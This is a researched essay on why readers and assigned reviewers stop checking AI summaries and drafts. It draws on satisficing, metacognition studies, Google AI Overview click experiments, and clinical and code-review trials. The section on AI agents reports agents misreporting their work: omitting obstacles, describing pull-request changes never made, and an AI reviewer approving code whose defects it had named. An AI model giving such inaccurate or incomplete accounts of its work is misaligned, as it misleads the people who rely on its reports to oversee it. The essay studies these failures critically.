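Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, reviewed more than 60 years of research and concluded that satisficing typically does worse than calculating the best choice when people know the odds, but can be highly effective when they don't. The councillor doesn't know how often her colleague's chatbot makes mistakes about bridges, so satisficing could work well for her. That depends on whether the signs she uses to decide that a summary is good enough have much to do with whether it is faithful.

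### How people decide that they have enough

In psychology, a *stopping rule* is the condition under which someone ends a search. In 2007, Browne, Pitts and Wetherbe had 115 students search the web for a television, a job, and a map of the Battle of Fallen Timbers, which they then had to draw from memory. Afterwards the students wrote why they had stopped searching, and the researchers sorted their answers into five rules. Gerhart and Windsor repeated the experiment in *Cognitive Stopping Rules in a New Online Reality* (2017) with 124 students, who described the battlefield in words instead of drawing it. The table shows the share of students who used each rule in the repeat.

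| Rule | The person stops when | Television | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental list | every item on a list made beforehand has an answer | 54.0% | 5.6% |
| Single criterion | the one thing that matters has an answer | 24.2% | 5.6% |
| Magnitude threshold | there seems to be enough information | 8.9% | 57.3% |
| Representational stability | their overall picture has stopped changing | 7.3% | 18.5% |
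| Difference threshold | new information no longer adds anything | 5.6% | 11.3% |

The 2007 results were similar, with 54.8% using a mental list for the television task and 48.7% stopping the map task when they felt they had enough. The exact percentages are uncertain because people may not know why they stopped, and the three coders in the repeat agreed only moderately before discussing the hard cases. But the contrast between the two tasks is large and appeared both times. People tend to work through a list when they know what they need, and otherwise stop when they feel they have enough.

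A summary could end the search early under any of these rules. Suppose the councillor wants to know the cost, the weight limit and the closure dates. The summary gives her all three in two minutes, which completes her list, but the bearings weren't on it because she didn't know to ask about them. If she instead stops when she is learning nothing new, she may open the report, find that its first pages repeat the summary, and close it long before page 47. Gerhart and Windsor suggest that software could keep people searching on unfamiliar topics by pointing out what is unique in each new item. Neither experiment involved summaries, though, so it is a guess that they would affect searches in these ways.

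In the 1980s, the education researcher David Perkins and his colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked people about public questions, such as whether a deposit on bottles would reduce litter. Most people gave a few reasons, largely on one side, and stopped. Perkins concluded that people build an account of the situation and check whether it makes sense, without asking what might be wrong with it. In later work, people gave many more arguments against their own view when an interviewer pressed them for some, so they had stopped before running out of things to say.

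Perkins's participants had to build their own accounts, and some of them must have run into difficulties. The reader of a summary receives an account that already makes sense. An omission doesn't make it less coherent, and may even make it more so. For example, "The bridge needs repainting and some repairs to corroded girders" is tidier than an account that also mentions two bearings in unknown condition.

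### The feeling of rightness

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people think at once that it costs ten, and that answer feels right. Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook called this immediate sense of being correct the *feeling of rightness*, and in *Intuition, Reason, and Metacognition* (2011) they measured how it affects further thinking.

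Participants worked on four kinds of reasoning problem, with a separate group for each kind. They gave the first answer that came to mind and rated how right it felt, then had as long as they liked to reconsider. They spent less time rethinking answers that had felt right, and were less likely to change them. These tended to be the answers that had come to mind quickly.

Ease therefore seems to affect how long people think as well as what they believe, so a fluent summary may make the councillor feel that the matter needs no more thought. But the experiment did not manipulate the feeling of rightness, so part of the pattern could be due to some problems being easier than others. People would also be right to spend less time on answers more likely to be correct.

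In 2013, Thompson and other colleagues compared two kinds of ease, how quickly an answer comes to mind and how easy the problem is to read. Answers that came quickly felt more right, but clear print made no difference to that feeling. People spent longer on problems in hard-to-read print but didn't change their answers more often. This suggests that a summary's clear print matters less than the fact that it gives an answer straight away. But Thompson's participants rated answers they had thought of themselves, and a reader might be warier of an answer that comes from a chatbot.

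### A standard that falls with time

Feelings of rightness concern the start of thinking, but Rakefet Ackerman, a psychologist who studies how people monitor their own reasoning, asked what makes them stop. People are least confident in the answers they spend longest on. This conflicts with an older theory that people work on a problem until their confidence reaches a target. If that were true, they would be at least that confident in every answer they give, however long it took.

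Ackerman proposes in *The Diminishing Criterion Model for Metacognitive Regulation of Time Investment* (2014) that the level of confidence people aim for falls as time passes. A person who at first wants to be nearly certain will settle for less after ten minutes. In her experiments, people grew more confident as they worked on a problem, but they still had low confidence in their answers to problems that took a long time. They compromised more when incentives were low or time was short. The pattern remained even when they could answer "don't know."

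A straight-line version of the model shows how a fluent summary might affect checking. Let $c_0$ be the reader's confidence at the start and $g$ the amount it rises per minute of checking. Let $T_0$ be the confidence she demands at the start and $k$ the amount that demand falls per minute. She stops when the two meet:

$$c_0 + g\,t = T_0 - k\,t \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t = \frac{T_0 - c_0}{g + k}$$

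Suppose a reader wants to be 90% sure at first, but each minute of checking lowers that threshold by two points and raises her confidence by two points. If a dense technical passage leaves her 70% confident, she checks for five minutes and stops at 80%. If a smooth summary of the same passage leaves her 86% confident, she checks for one minute and stops at 88%, so she checks less and ends up more confident.

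The same model may describe what happens after she opens the report. Over sixty pages, the certainty she demands has time to fall, and by page 40 she may settle for very little. If she stops there, she has checked part of the report but missed the note about the bearings on page 47. But Ackerman studied problems that take minutes at most, and nobody knows whether the same decline continues over two hours of reading.

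### When stopping is reasonable

People who don't check a summary have often made the right decision. Suppose that checking takes 15 minutes, that acting on an error costs the equivalent of 100 minutes, and that a check finds 80% of errors. Let $p$ be the chance that the summary contains such an error, $d$ the chance that a check finds it, $L$ the cost of an error and $C$ the cost of checking. Checking pays when:

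$$p\,d\,L > C \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C}{d\,L} = \frac{15}{0.8 \times 100} = 18.75\%$$

If the true chance of an error is 10%, a check saves eight minutes on average but takes 15, so a reader is right to stop at the summary even if it turns out to be wrong. If the true chance is 20%, a check saves 16 minutes on average and is just worth doing. If smooth prose makes that 20% chance feel like 10%, she will stop when she should have checked. An observer would see the same behaviour in both cases, and would need to know the real error rate and how much time she would lose to a mistake to tell them apart.

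In the table, the true chance of an error is always 20% and the reader always believes that it is 10%.

| Cost of an error (minutes) | Checking pays above | What she does | What she should do | Average loss (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37.5% | stops | stop | 0 |
| 100 | 18.75% | stops | check | 1 |
| 150 | 12.5% | stops | check | 9 |
| 200 | 9.4% | checks | check | 0 |

Her false confidence does harm only when an error would lose her between about 94 and 188 minutes. Checking isn't worth her time when she would lose less than that, and when she would lose more, she checks despite underestimating the risk. Even in the worst case, she loses less than 15 minutes on average, which is the time one check takes. Underestimating the risk by half is therefore a fairly mild problem for a reader who weighs her time this carefully.

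A larger misjudgement loses her much more time. If a 20% chance of an error feels like 1%, she will skip checks whenever an error would lose her less than 1,875 minutes, and the average loss can reach 285 minutes. Nobody has measured how much less likely smooth prose makes an error in an AI summary seem, so it isn't clear which of these cases is closer to real life.

The calculation also assumes that the reader bears the consequences of her own mistakes, and the councillor mostly doesn't. If the bridge closes without warning, thousands of people will lose time, but the worst she will face is perhaps an uncomfortable evening at a public meeting. Correcting her impression of the summary would not help, because she could know the exact chance of an error and still find that checking isn't worth it to her.

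Omissions take longer to find than contradictions. A reader who spends 15 minutes checking the summary's statements might find 80% of the contradictions but will find few omissions. If reading the full report takes two hours and would reveal 80% of the omissions, and the chance of a serious omission is 20%, reading it saves time on average only when missing the omission would waste more than 750 minutes. Even a sensible reader will therefore miss more omissions than contradictions.

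### Google searches with the summary removed

Google places an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, on the results page of many searches. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a field experiment on whether the summary stops people from visiting the websites below it. The participants were 1,065 people in the United States who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer. They all installed an extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks in January and February 2026.

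The extension randomly assigned people to three groups. It left Google unchanged for 396 people, removed any AI Overview and closed the gap on the page for 374, and sent 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. In the two main groups, over 95% of those who answered the closing survey had noticed no change or weren't sure, so few people could have adjusted their behaviour to suit the researchers.

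Agarwal and Sen revised their results in June 2026. The trade publication PPC Land reported that the two main groups made 68,089 searches, about 41% of which triggered an AI Overview. On those searches, people who saw the Overview made an average of 0.37 visits per search to outside websites through unpaid links, compared with 0.62 when the extension hid it. With the Overview, 73% of searches ended without such a visit, compared with 54% when it was hidden. *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) gives the differences as 39.8% fewer clicks and 34.5% more zero-click searches. The groups behaved alike on searches that didn't trigger an Overview, as expected if the extension changed nothing else.

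This is good evidence that the Overviews cause people to open fewer pages. But in over half of these searches, people opened no page even when they saw no Overview. Of every 73 searches that ended on Google with the Overview present, about 54 would probably have ended there anyway. People had already been stopping at the results page for years, because the short extracts under the links often contain the answer.

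The effect came almost entirely from Overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than 87% of them. Removing one from the top raised clicks by 88%, and most of the extra clicks went to the highest-ranked results. Removing one from further down made no measurable difference. That fits satisficing, because a person who reads from the top and stops at the first adequate answer never reaches the links. However, Google chose the positions, and it may put the Overview lower when it expects people to want a particular website, who would have clicked anyway. Agarwal and Sen acknowledge that only an experiment with random placement could separate these explanations. In the experiment on raw milk and fluoridation, the researchers randomised placement, but they measured attitudes and the links didn't work.

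The kind of search also mattered. Hiding the Overview added 0.26 clicks per search when people were looking for information, which was the purpose of about 71% of searches. The researchers found no reliable effect when people wanted to reach a particular site or buy something, although these searches were fewer and the estimates less precise. A summary can tell someone how long to boil an egg, but someone who wants to log in to a bank still has to visit its site.

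In their April draft, Agarwal and Sen also found that the Overviews reduced clicks more among people over 37 and people who were comfortable using AI tools. Trust in AI-generated information made no reliable difference. These comparisons are weak evidence, since the researchers tested five characteristics and the two differences only just reached significance.

None of this shows that fluent prose makes people stop at the summary. When the extension removed the Overview, it took away an answer, a block of smooth text and the most prominent item on the page all at once. People might also stop at a clumsily written answer if it were at the top.

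### People were equally satisfied either way

At the end of the two weeks, participants rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find, each on a five-point scale. People who had seen AI Overviews gave almost exactly the same ratings as people who hadn't.

In *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, an interview with Seufert, Agarwal suggested that people use the Overview because it is in front of them, and are just as happy with the links when it isn't. He added that people might forget a small gain in convenience on each search within two weeks. The survey could still detect a large change. People in the AI Mode group rated their satisfaction 1.14 points lower, which probably understates their dislike, because many of those who disliked AI Mode most had already dropped out.

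People in the Overview group might have opened the links if they had felt they were missing something, but the ratings show no sign of that feeling. Searchers who feel equally well served whether or not they have opened a page can't use that feeling to judge when they should open one.

People might learn to scroll past the Overviews if given more than two weeks, though some evidence suggests that this doesn't happen quickly. After the main experiment, about 60% of participants kept the extension, and the researchers swapped the two groups, so that those who had been seeing Overviews no longer did. Sen told Seufert that the results were consistent in both periods. But most of these people had already had many months to get used to AI Overviews by then, so the experiment mostly measured settled habits.

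### Pew's browsing records and Google's objections

Before this experiment, the most widely quoted figures came from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). Pew analysed 68,879 Google searches that 900 US adults made in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary 1% of the time. They ended their browsing session after 26% of pages with a summary and 16% of pages without one.

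Pew also reported that 58% of the 900 made at least one search that produced an AI summary. This is probably the source of the 58% that Quan and Shen cite. If so, the figure includes everyone whose searches produced a summary, whether or not they relied on it.

Pew compared searches that produced a summary with different searches that didn't, which makes the cause hard to establish. Google produced a summary for 60% of searches that began with a question word such as "who" or "why", but for only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who types a question may need only a sentence in reply, whereas someone who types the name of a shop probably wants its website. These people would click at different rates even without summaries. Pew also reran the March searches in April to reconstruct what people saw, and Google might have added or dropped some summaries in between. Such errors would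 usually make the two groups of searches look more alike than they were.

In a statement quoted by PPC Land, Google said the study used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset" that did not represent search traffic. Two weeks later, Liz Reid, who runs Google Search, wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (2025) that the total number of unpaid clicks from Google to websites had been relatively stable over the past year. She didn't publish the data behind this claim.

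Her statement and Pew's finding about individual searches could both be true. If people search more often, Google can send out as many clicks as before while each search produces fewer. Agarwal and Sen found that Overviews did not change how often people searched, but they couldn't have seen growth that takes a year. The main objection to Pew's result is that the drop in clicks may come from which searches Pew happened to collect. Agarwal and Sen's experiment makes that objection much weaker, because they assigned people at random and still found a drop of about 40%. Pew's figures work out to a drop of 47%, though the two numbers aren't strictly comparable because Pew recorded only what people did next.

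Google's Liz Reid also defends Google by arguing that AI mostly cuts "bounce" clicks, in which a person opens a page, picks up a fact and leaves (Search Engine Land, *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*). If she is right, the lost visits didn't involve much reading.

Agarwal and Sen could test this. Overviews would have prevented about 40% of the visits in the group without them. If most of those visits had been quick looks, that group should have had noticeably more visits of under ten seconds, but it didn't. Its members also didn't return to the results page more often or spend less time on the sites they opened. The time measurements are imprecise, as the researchers say, but together the three measures suggest that Overviews also replace visits in which people would have spent some time on the page.

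### How little a click reveals about checking

The drop from 0.62 to 0.37 shows that many people now get their answer from the summary instead of opening a page. It doesn't show a fall in scrutiny, because people in the group without Overviews had no summary to check and opened pages to find an answer. It also doesn't show how many of the people who relied on the summary would have checked it.

Clicks on the links inside a summary are better evidence of checking. Pew saw these clicks on 1% of visits. Agarwal and Sen found that they made up about 8% of all clicks, which is still a small share. Some readers who clicked will have wanted to read more about the subject, without checking the summary. Other readers may have checked without clicking, by reading the extracts under the ordinary links or searching again in different words.

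Most searches also need little checking. Reid gives the example of someone asking when the next full moon is. If the date is wrong, the person will find out by looking at the sky, and the error will usually have no consequences. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an estimate that as many as 68% of US Google searches ended without a visit to a website in the first four months of 2026. Many of those searches must have been questions of this kind, and by the same reasoning as in the 15-minute check, the people who asked them were right to stop at the summary.

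A reader who doesn't open a link hasn't necessarily missed an error. Suppose 1,000 people each read a summary, one summary in ten is wrong, and ten people open a cited page. Then 990 people haven't opened a source, but at most 100 have taken away an error, and some of those will have noticed that something was odd. Click records also don't show how many of the 100 errors mattered.

Researchers could use Agarwal and Sen's method to better test whether readers are selective about when they stop at the summary. A browser extension could save the text of every summary, and experts could then grade a sample against the cited pages. If people opened more sources when the summary was wrong, or when the subject was their health rather than something minor, that would suggest they stop selectively. If they clicked equally rarely in every case, there would be much more reason to worry that they stop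 when they should check.

### What people learn when they stop early

A reader who stops at a summary may understand the subject less deeply, even if the summary is accurate. In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), marketing professors Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun found that chatbot users learned faster but less deeply than people who searched the web. They attribute the difference to the fact that web searchers have to find and combine sources themselves, which a summary does for the reader.

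*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes Melumad and Yun's main experiments. In one, 1,104 people learned about planting a vegetable garden from either ChatGPT or a Google search, then wrote advice as if for a friend. The two groups might have found different facts, so Melumad and Yun repeated the experiment with 1,979 people. Each person typed one query and received the same information whatever they typed, either as a set of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. In a third experiment, on healthy living, everyone used Google, but only some had its AI Overview.

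People who learned from AI summaries spent less time on the subject and reported learning fewer new things. They also put less thought into their advice and felt it was less their own. Their advice was shorter and more alike. infoDOCKET (2025) reports that 1,501 other people, who didn't know how the writers had learned, rated the advice based on AI summaries as less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

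The result most relevant to scrutiny is that the differences persisted when the AI summaries came with live links to web pages. In this experiment, adding links to a summary did not bring readers up to the level of people who had only the links, even though they could open the sources. Agarwal and Sen's data are consistent with this, since few of the clicks they recorded came from links inside the Overviews.

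"Shallower" needs some care because Melumad and Yun judged depth from people's own reports and from the advice they wrote. Short advice may come from someone who knows little, or from someone who has seen a crisp list and thinks a friend would want one too. Participants were also paid the same amount however good their advice was, and in the early experiments the friend was imaginary. Under those conditions, stopping early was a reasonable choice, and Ackerman's work suggests that people settle for less when they have little to gain. But Melumad and Yun found the same pattern with topics that mattered personally to the participants, so low motivation is less likely to explain all of it.

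Whether the councillor needs deep knowledge depends on what she will use it for. Two accurate pages may be enough for her to cast a vote. To answer residents who ask why the bridge has to close, she would probably do better to spend an hour reading the report, even if the summary contained every fact she ended up using. She would also have more knowledge to help her spot a mistake in a later summary. Melumad and Yun's experiment with fixed content can't confirm that, because both groups received the same information and neither had to find an error.

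## Why assigned reviewers miss errors in machine-written drafts

Hospitals and software companies often make checking someone's job. A doctor has to approve an AI's draft before it enters a patient's record, and a developer has to approve AI-written code before it becomes part of a product. These reviewers have less excuse for stopping early than the councillor, since nobody asked her to check her summary and other people would suffer most if she got the bridge wrong. They often have the source open already, yet they still miss many errors.

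Most experiments on reviewers used drafts or advice. Unless the draft condensed a longer record, the results apply to summaries only by inference, because someone reading a summary wants to learn what the source contains, not to correct a text that other people will rely on.

### Three minutes to edit a hospital stay

One study did use drafts of that kind. When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a *hospital course*, a short account of why the patient came in, what treatment they had and how it went. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write hospital courses from the notes on 100 admissions to NYU Langone Health in New York. Ten resident physicians (doctors in specialist training) spent ten minutes on each patient's record. They then had three minutes to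 improve each hospital course, without being told whether the AI or the patient's own doctors had written it.

The residents changed an average of 31.5% of each AI text and 44.8% of each doctor's text. Eight senior physicians then compared the edited versions, again without knowing who had written the originals. They found the AI versions more complete and saw no reliable difference in overall quality. But the AI versions contained more *confabulations*, the study's term for invented or erroneous statements. In 200 comparisons of confabulations, the physicians favoured the doctor's text 52 times and the AI's 19 times, and rated the other 129 as ties. In 43 of the 52, they judged the doctor's text only slightly better.

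Residents may have edited the AI texts less because the texts were better or because the residents read them less critically. The edited versions were about equally good overall, so the AI texts probably did need less work. Small and colleagues call their result on confabulations the first evidence that AI drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors.

However, the senior physicians saw only the edited texts. Suppose each AI text started with four errors and each doctor's text with two, and the residents removed half the errors from each. The AI texts would end up with more errors even though the residents had checked both equally well. To measure how well they checked, someone would have to count the errors before and after editing.

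The time limits may also have left more errors in the drafts, as the researchers acknowledge. The British general practitioners in Shemtob's study needed a median of seven minutes to read a record of ten consultations, and the patients in the time-limited study had spent nearly six days in hospital on average. The tested version of the software is also out of date. Its models couldn't process a whole record, so they worked from summaries of summaries, which often put events in the wrong order. Newer models don't need to do this, and the software now links each fact in a draft to the note it came from.

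### Replies to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested doctors on shorter texts, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. They gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to review. Four replies contained serious errors: one had a typo in a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, one overlooked signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

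*Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, from the PcMED Project, reports that at least 13 of 20 doctors missed each of four errors in AI-written replies. The average doctor missed two thirds of the errors, and only one doctor corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each flawed reply unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the reply but left the error in. Hospitals that count edits as evidence of careful review would therefore overestimate how much checking takes place.

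The doctors had the patient's message in front of them, so failing to open the source doesn't explain why they missed the ketoacidosis. A busy doctor might have missed it without an AI draft too. The doctors let most of the errors through in review, but no group wrote replies from scratch, so the experiment can't show how many of those errors they would have avoided by working alone.

Doctors discard most AI-drafted replies to patients. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 health professionals in New York, who used only 19.4% of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live trials had to edit nearly all the drafts before sending them. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors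 and unnecessary details in the drafts give doctors more editing to do. Doctors notice many faults, but these figures don't show how many errors remain in the replies they send.

Review can work very well for some kinds of text. O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, cite a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Someone who has just dictated a note knows what it should contain, and a misheard word often looks odd on the page. A language model's errors, however, usually come in sensible sentences. O'Kane and colleagues add that omissions may be particularly hard to find in AI-drafted notes. In the research they review, models left out 3.45% of the sentences in consultation transcripts, while 1.47% of the sentences in the notes were hallucinations. But about 44% of the hallucinations could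 have caused major harm, compared with 17% of the omissions.

### Wrong advice for trained doctors

Training in how AI fails might have helped the doctors in Biro's study. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of such training, including how to evaluate a model's output. *Automation bias* means accepting a machine's output when available evidence shows it is wrong. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

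Physicians whose ChatGPT recommendations included errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5%. If the six cases were equally hard and the whole difference came from the three with flawed advice, they still got about 62% of those three right. But according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the errors was probably larger than these differences.

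The trial compared wrong advice with correct advice and had no group without advice, so part of the gap is help that only one group received. That help may be large, since LUMS, the Pakistani university where Qazi works, reports that physicians in another of his trials scored 71% with GPT-4o and 43% with conventional resources. The physicians who received some flawed advice may still have done better than they would have without any advice.

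A simulation with 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, did measure how they performed without AI. Correct advice helped them a great deal, but incorrect advice made them significantly less accurate than they were with no advice. The Pakistani trial also had no untrained physicians for comparison, so the training may have given some protection. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later trial that added a nudge for 72 AI-trained physicians.

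### What AI agents report about their own work

An AI *agent* is a model that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running programs, and then usually writes a report on what it did. The report summarizes the record of that work. Someone who reads that the agent fixed a fault and that all tests passed may have hundreds of steps to check.

OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that its new models more often failed to mention obstacles in two of its tests. A summary that doesn't mention the uninspected bearings has the same kind of fault.

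Leith (2026), in *Between the Commits*, checked the claims Claude made in its replies while writing a 21,000-line program. Claude was right 94.3% of the time when it reported or verified a fact, 89.3% when it diagnosed the cause of a problem, and 79.4% when it proposed a design change. Roughly one reply in four or five contained at least one error. These figures are consistent because a reply usually makes several claims. If it makes four, each with a 94.3% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is about 79%. The results come from a single project, and checking the claims in a reply doesn't reveal what it leaves out.

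A larger study also covers omissions. Developers submit a change to a program as a *pull request*, which combines the new code with a description that summarizes it for the reviewer, who can open the code with a click. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 pull requests by five AI agents and found that 1.7% had descriptions that badly mismatched the code. They detected these with a crude score, based on things like whether a description that mentions tests comes with changes to test files. The score missed nearly half of the mismatches in a sample the researchers checked by hand, so the true rate is probably somewhat higher.

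The researchers also classified 432 descriptions that were partly or wholly wrong. About 45% claimed changes that the agent hadn't made, and 22% left out significant changes.

Projects accepted only 28.3% of the mismatched pull requests, compared with 80.0% of the others, which suggests that reviewers noticed many of the mismatches. But GitHub Copilot produced 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests, and projects accepted only 3.4% of those. Many may have been unfinished, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check for empty changes and work-in-progress markers. Without Copilot, projects accepted about 62% of mismatched pull requests and 82% of the rest, so they accepted most of the mismatched pull requests from the other four agents. Accepting them isn't always a mistake, because the code can be good even if the description is wrong.

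### How developers review AI-written code

Developers say they check AI-written code more carefully. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people who review code, and 61.1% said they require more evidence before they approve an AI's changes than a person's. If they still had doubts at the end of a review, 43.9% would block an AI's change, compared with 19.4% for a person's. Some records of real reviews fit this. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that people exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on code written by people.

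Many AI-written code changes get no review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests on GitHub, a site where developers share code, had none. In projects that also had human-written pull requests, 71% of the agents' pull requests received a review, compared with 65% of the people's, but other AI systems did much of the reviewing. The paper's counts imply that a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's. About 26% of people's comments on the agents' work were instructions to an AI, compared with 2% on people's work, so similar participation rates do not necessarily mean similar amounts of checking.

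Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. Participants spent up to 60% more time looking at the labelled code. The distance their eyes jumped between stops didn't change, which the researchers take as a sign that participants read the labelled code no more thoroughly. That is only a rough measure of thoroughness. The researchers had put faults into the code but didn't record who found them, so we don't know whether the extra time helped.

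Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept code revisions, some of them wrong. The experiment varied the complexity of the code and whether the label named a human or an AI author. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more wrong revisions when the code was more complex.

Complexity seems to have made errors in the code harder to see. If people had mainly approved code because it was easy to read, complex code should have made them more suspicious. An easy summary of a difficult source could therefore be the worst combination, because the reader feels little need to check it and finds it hard to check well. The councillor's two-page summary of sixty pages of engineering is an example.

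### How small losses of care multiply

A reader who catches an error in a summary usually has to doubt the summary, open the source, and then notice the error. The chance of a catch is the product of the chances at each step:

$$P(\text{catch}) = P(\text{doubt}) \times P(\text{open} \mid \text{doubt}) \times P(\text{notice} \mid \text{open})$$

As an invented example, suppose a reader has a 0.5 chance of doubting the summary, a 0.6 chance of opening the source if she doubts the summary, and a 0.7 chance of noticing the error if she opens the source. She then catches 21% of errors. Now suppose that easy prose makes her a fifth less likely to doubt the summary, a sense of already knowing enough makes her a fifth less likely to open the source, and her first impression makes her a fifth less likely to notice the error. The table shows the result, and the same calculation for an assigned reviewer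 who always opens the source.

| Reader | Doubt | Open | Notice | Catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reader | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Ordinary reader, each step cut by a fifth | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Assigned reviewer | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Assigned reviewer, noticing cut by a fifth | 1 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Three modest effects can therefore together halve the number of errors a reader catches, even if each looks unimportant in its own experiment. The ordinary reader goes from missing 79 errors in 100 to missing 89. The increase is larger for a careful reader. If she has a 95% chance of getting through each step, the same three effects raise the number she misses from 14 in 100 to 56.

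The doctors in Biro's study most closely resemble the assigned reviewer in the table, but they caught only about a third of the errors. Either the errors were much harder to notice than 0.7 implies, or the doctors didn't compare the reply with the message at all. Reviewers can skip that comparison even when the source is open on the screen.

Some reviews also fail after the reviewer has noticed the error. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested AI models as reviewers of faulty code. One model, Claude Haiku, accepted 28 wrong changes, including 16 whose defects it had named in its own review. People may do the same for different reasons, such as not wanting to delay a colleague. If a reviewer acts on 90% of the errors she notices, the 21% in the example becomes 19%.

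The calculation assumes that the three losses are separate, but they may overlap. Someone who doubts a particular sentence will know where to look in the source, so anything that reduces doubt may also make the error harder to notice. People also come across errors without having doubted anything. None of the experiments above measured all three steps, so nobody yet knows whether the losses multiply in this way.

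### Other reasons for missing errors

Reviewers may also miss errors for reasons unrelated to how well a draft reads. The table lists ease of reading and four other reasons, each with a change that should help reviewers catch more errors if that reason is the main one.

| Possible reason | Change that should help |
|---|---|
| Time pressure | Give reviewers longer |
| Justified trust | Make a missed error more costly to the reviewer |
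| Automation bias without any role for prose | Say that a colleague wrote the draft |
| Rare errors | Put errors in more of the drafts |
| Ease of reading | Write the same statements clumsily |

Time pressure must explain some of the misses. Three minutes is very little time to compare a hospital course with a record. AI can also add to the pressure by producing more text to review. In the New York message system, the software drafted a reply to every message, although 80% never got a response. But the physicians in the Pakistani trial had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, and flawed advice still affected them. If time were the only problem, reviewers with no deadline would miss few errors, however a draft was written.

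### When trust in the summary is reasonable

Reviewers may also check less because the system is usually right. In the earlier example, a 15-minute check was worthwhile only if the chance of a costly error was above 18.75%. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) gives some support for relaxed review of code. It examined whether developers at one company had to fix AI-written changes more often afterwards. Developers who submitted such changes were busier in general, but once the researchers adjusted for this, the difference in follow-up fixes was only 0.3 percentage points and could easily be chance. The researchers couldn't link a fix to the code it repaired, so they call the result suggestive.

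The best evidence on summaries comes from a small hospital pilot reported in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025). Eight physicians answered 19 questions about the history of each of eight heart-failure patients. They had every patient's record and, for some patients, also an AI summary that cited the original notes. With the summary available, they averaged 86.7% accuracy and took 9.45 minutes, compared with 88.1% and 10.30 minutes without it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

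Physicians who used the summary for more of the questions finished faster and were no less accurate. But they chose when to rely on it, and may have relied on it more when the answers were easy to find. The pilot was also too small to rule out some loss of accuracy. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that the effect of having the summary could be anywhere from a loss of about five percentage points in accuracy to a gain of nearly three.

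The physicians relied on the summary alone for 69.5% of the questions. The share was 82.7% for questions about earlier heart procedures, but only 27.6% for questions about reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, a common type of heart drug. They seem to have checked sensibly, opening the record when the summary didn't give them enough. The list of questions probably helped, because they would notice an omission when they couldn't answer a question from the summary. The councillor has no such list, and the pilot didn't test whether the physicians missed anything outside the 19 questions.

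Trust is harder to justify in Biro's study, where four of the 18 replies contained a serious error and one of those errors, involving ketoacidosis, could have killed a child. The doctors may not have known that errors were so common, but ketoacidosis is dangerous enough to justify a careful reading even if errors were rare.

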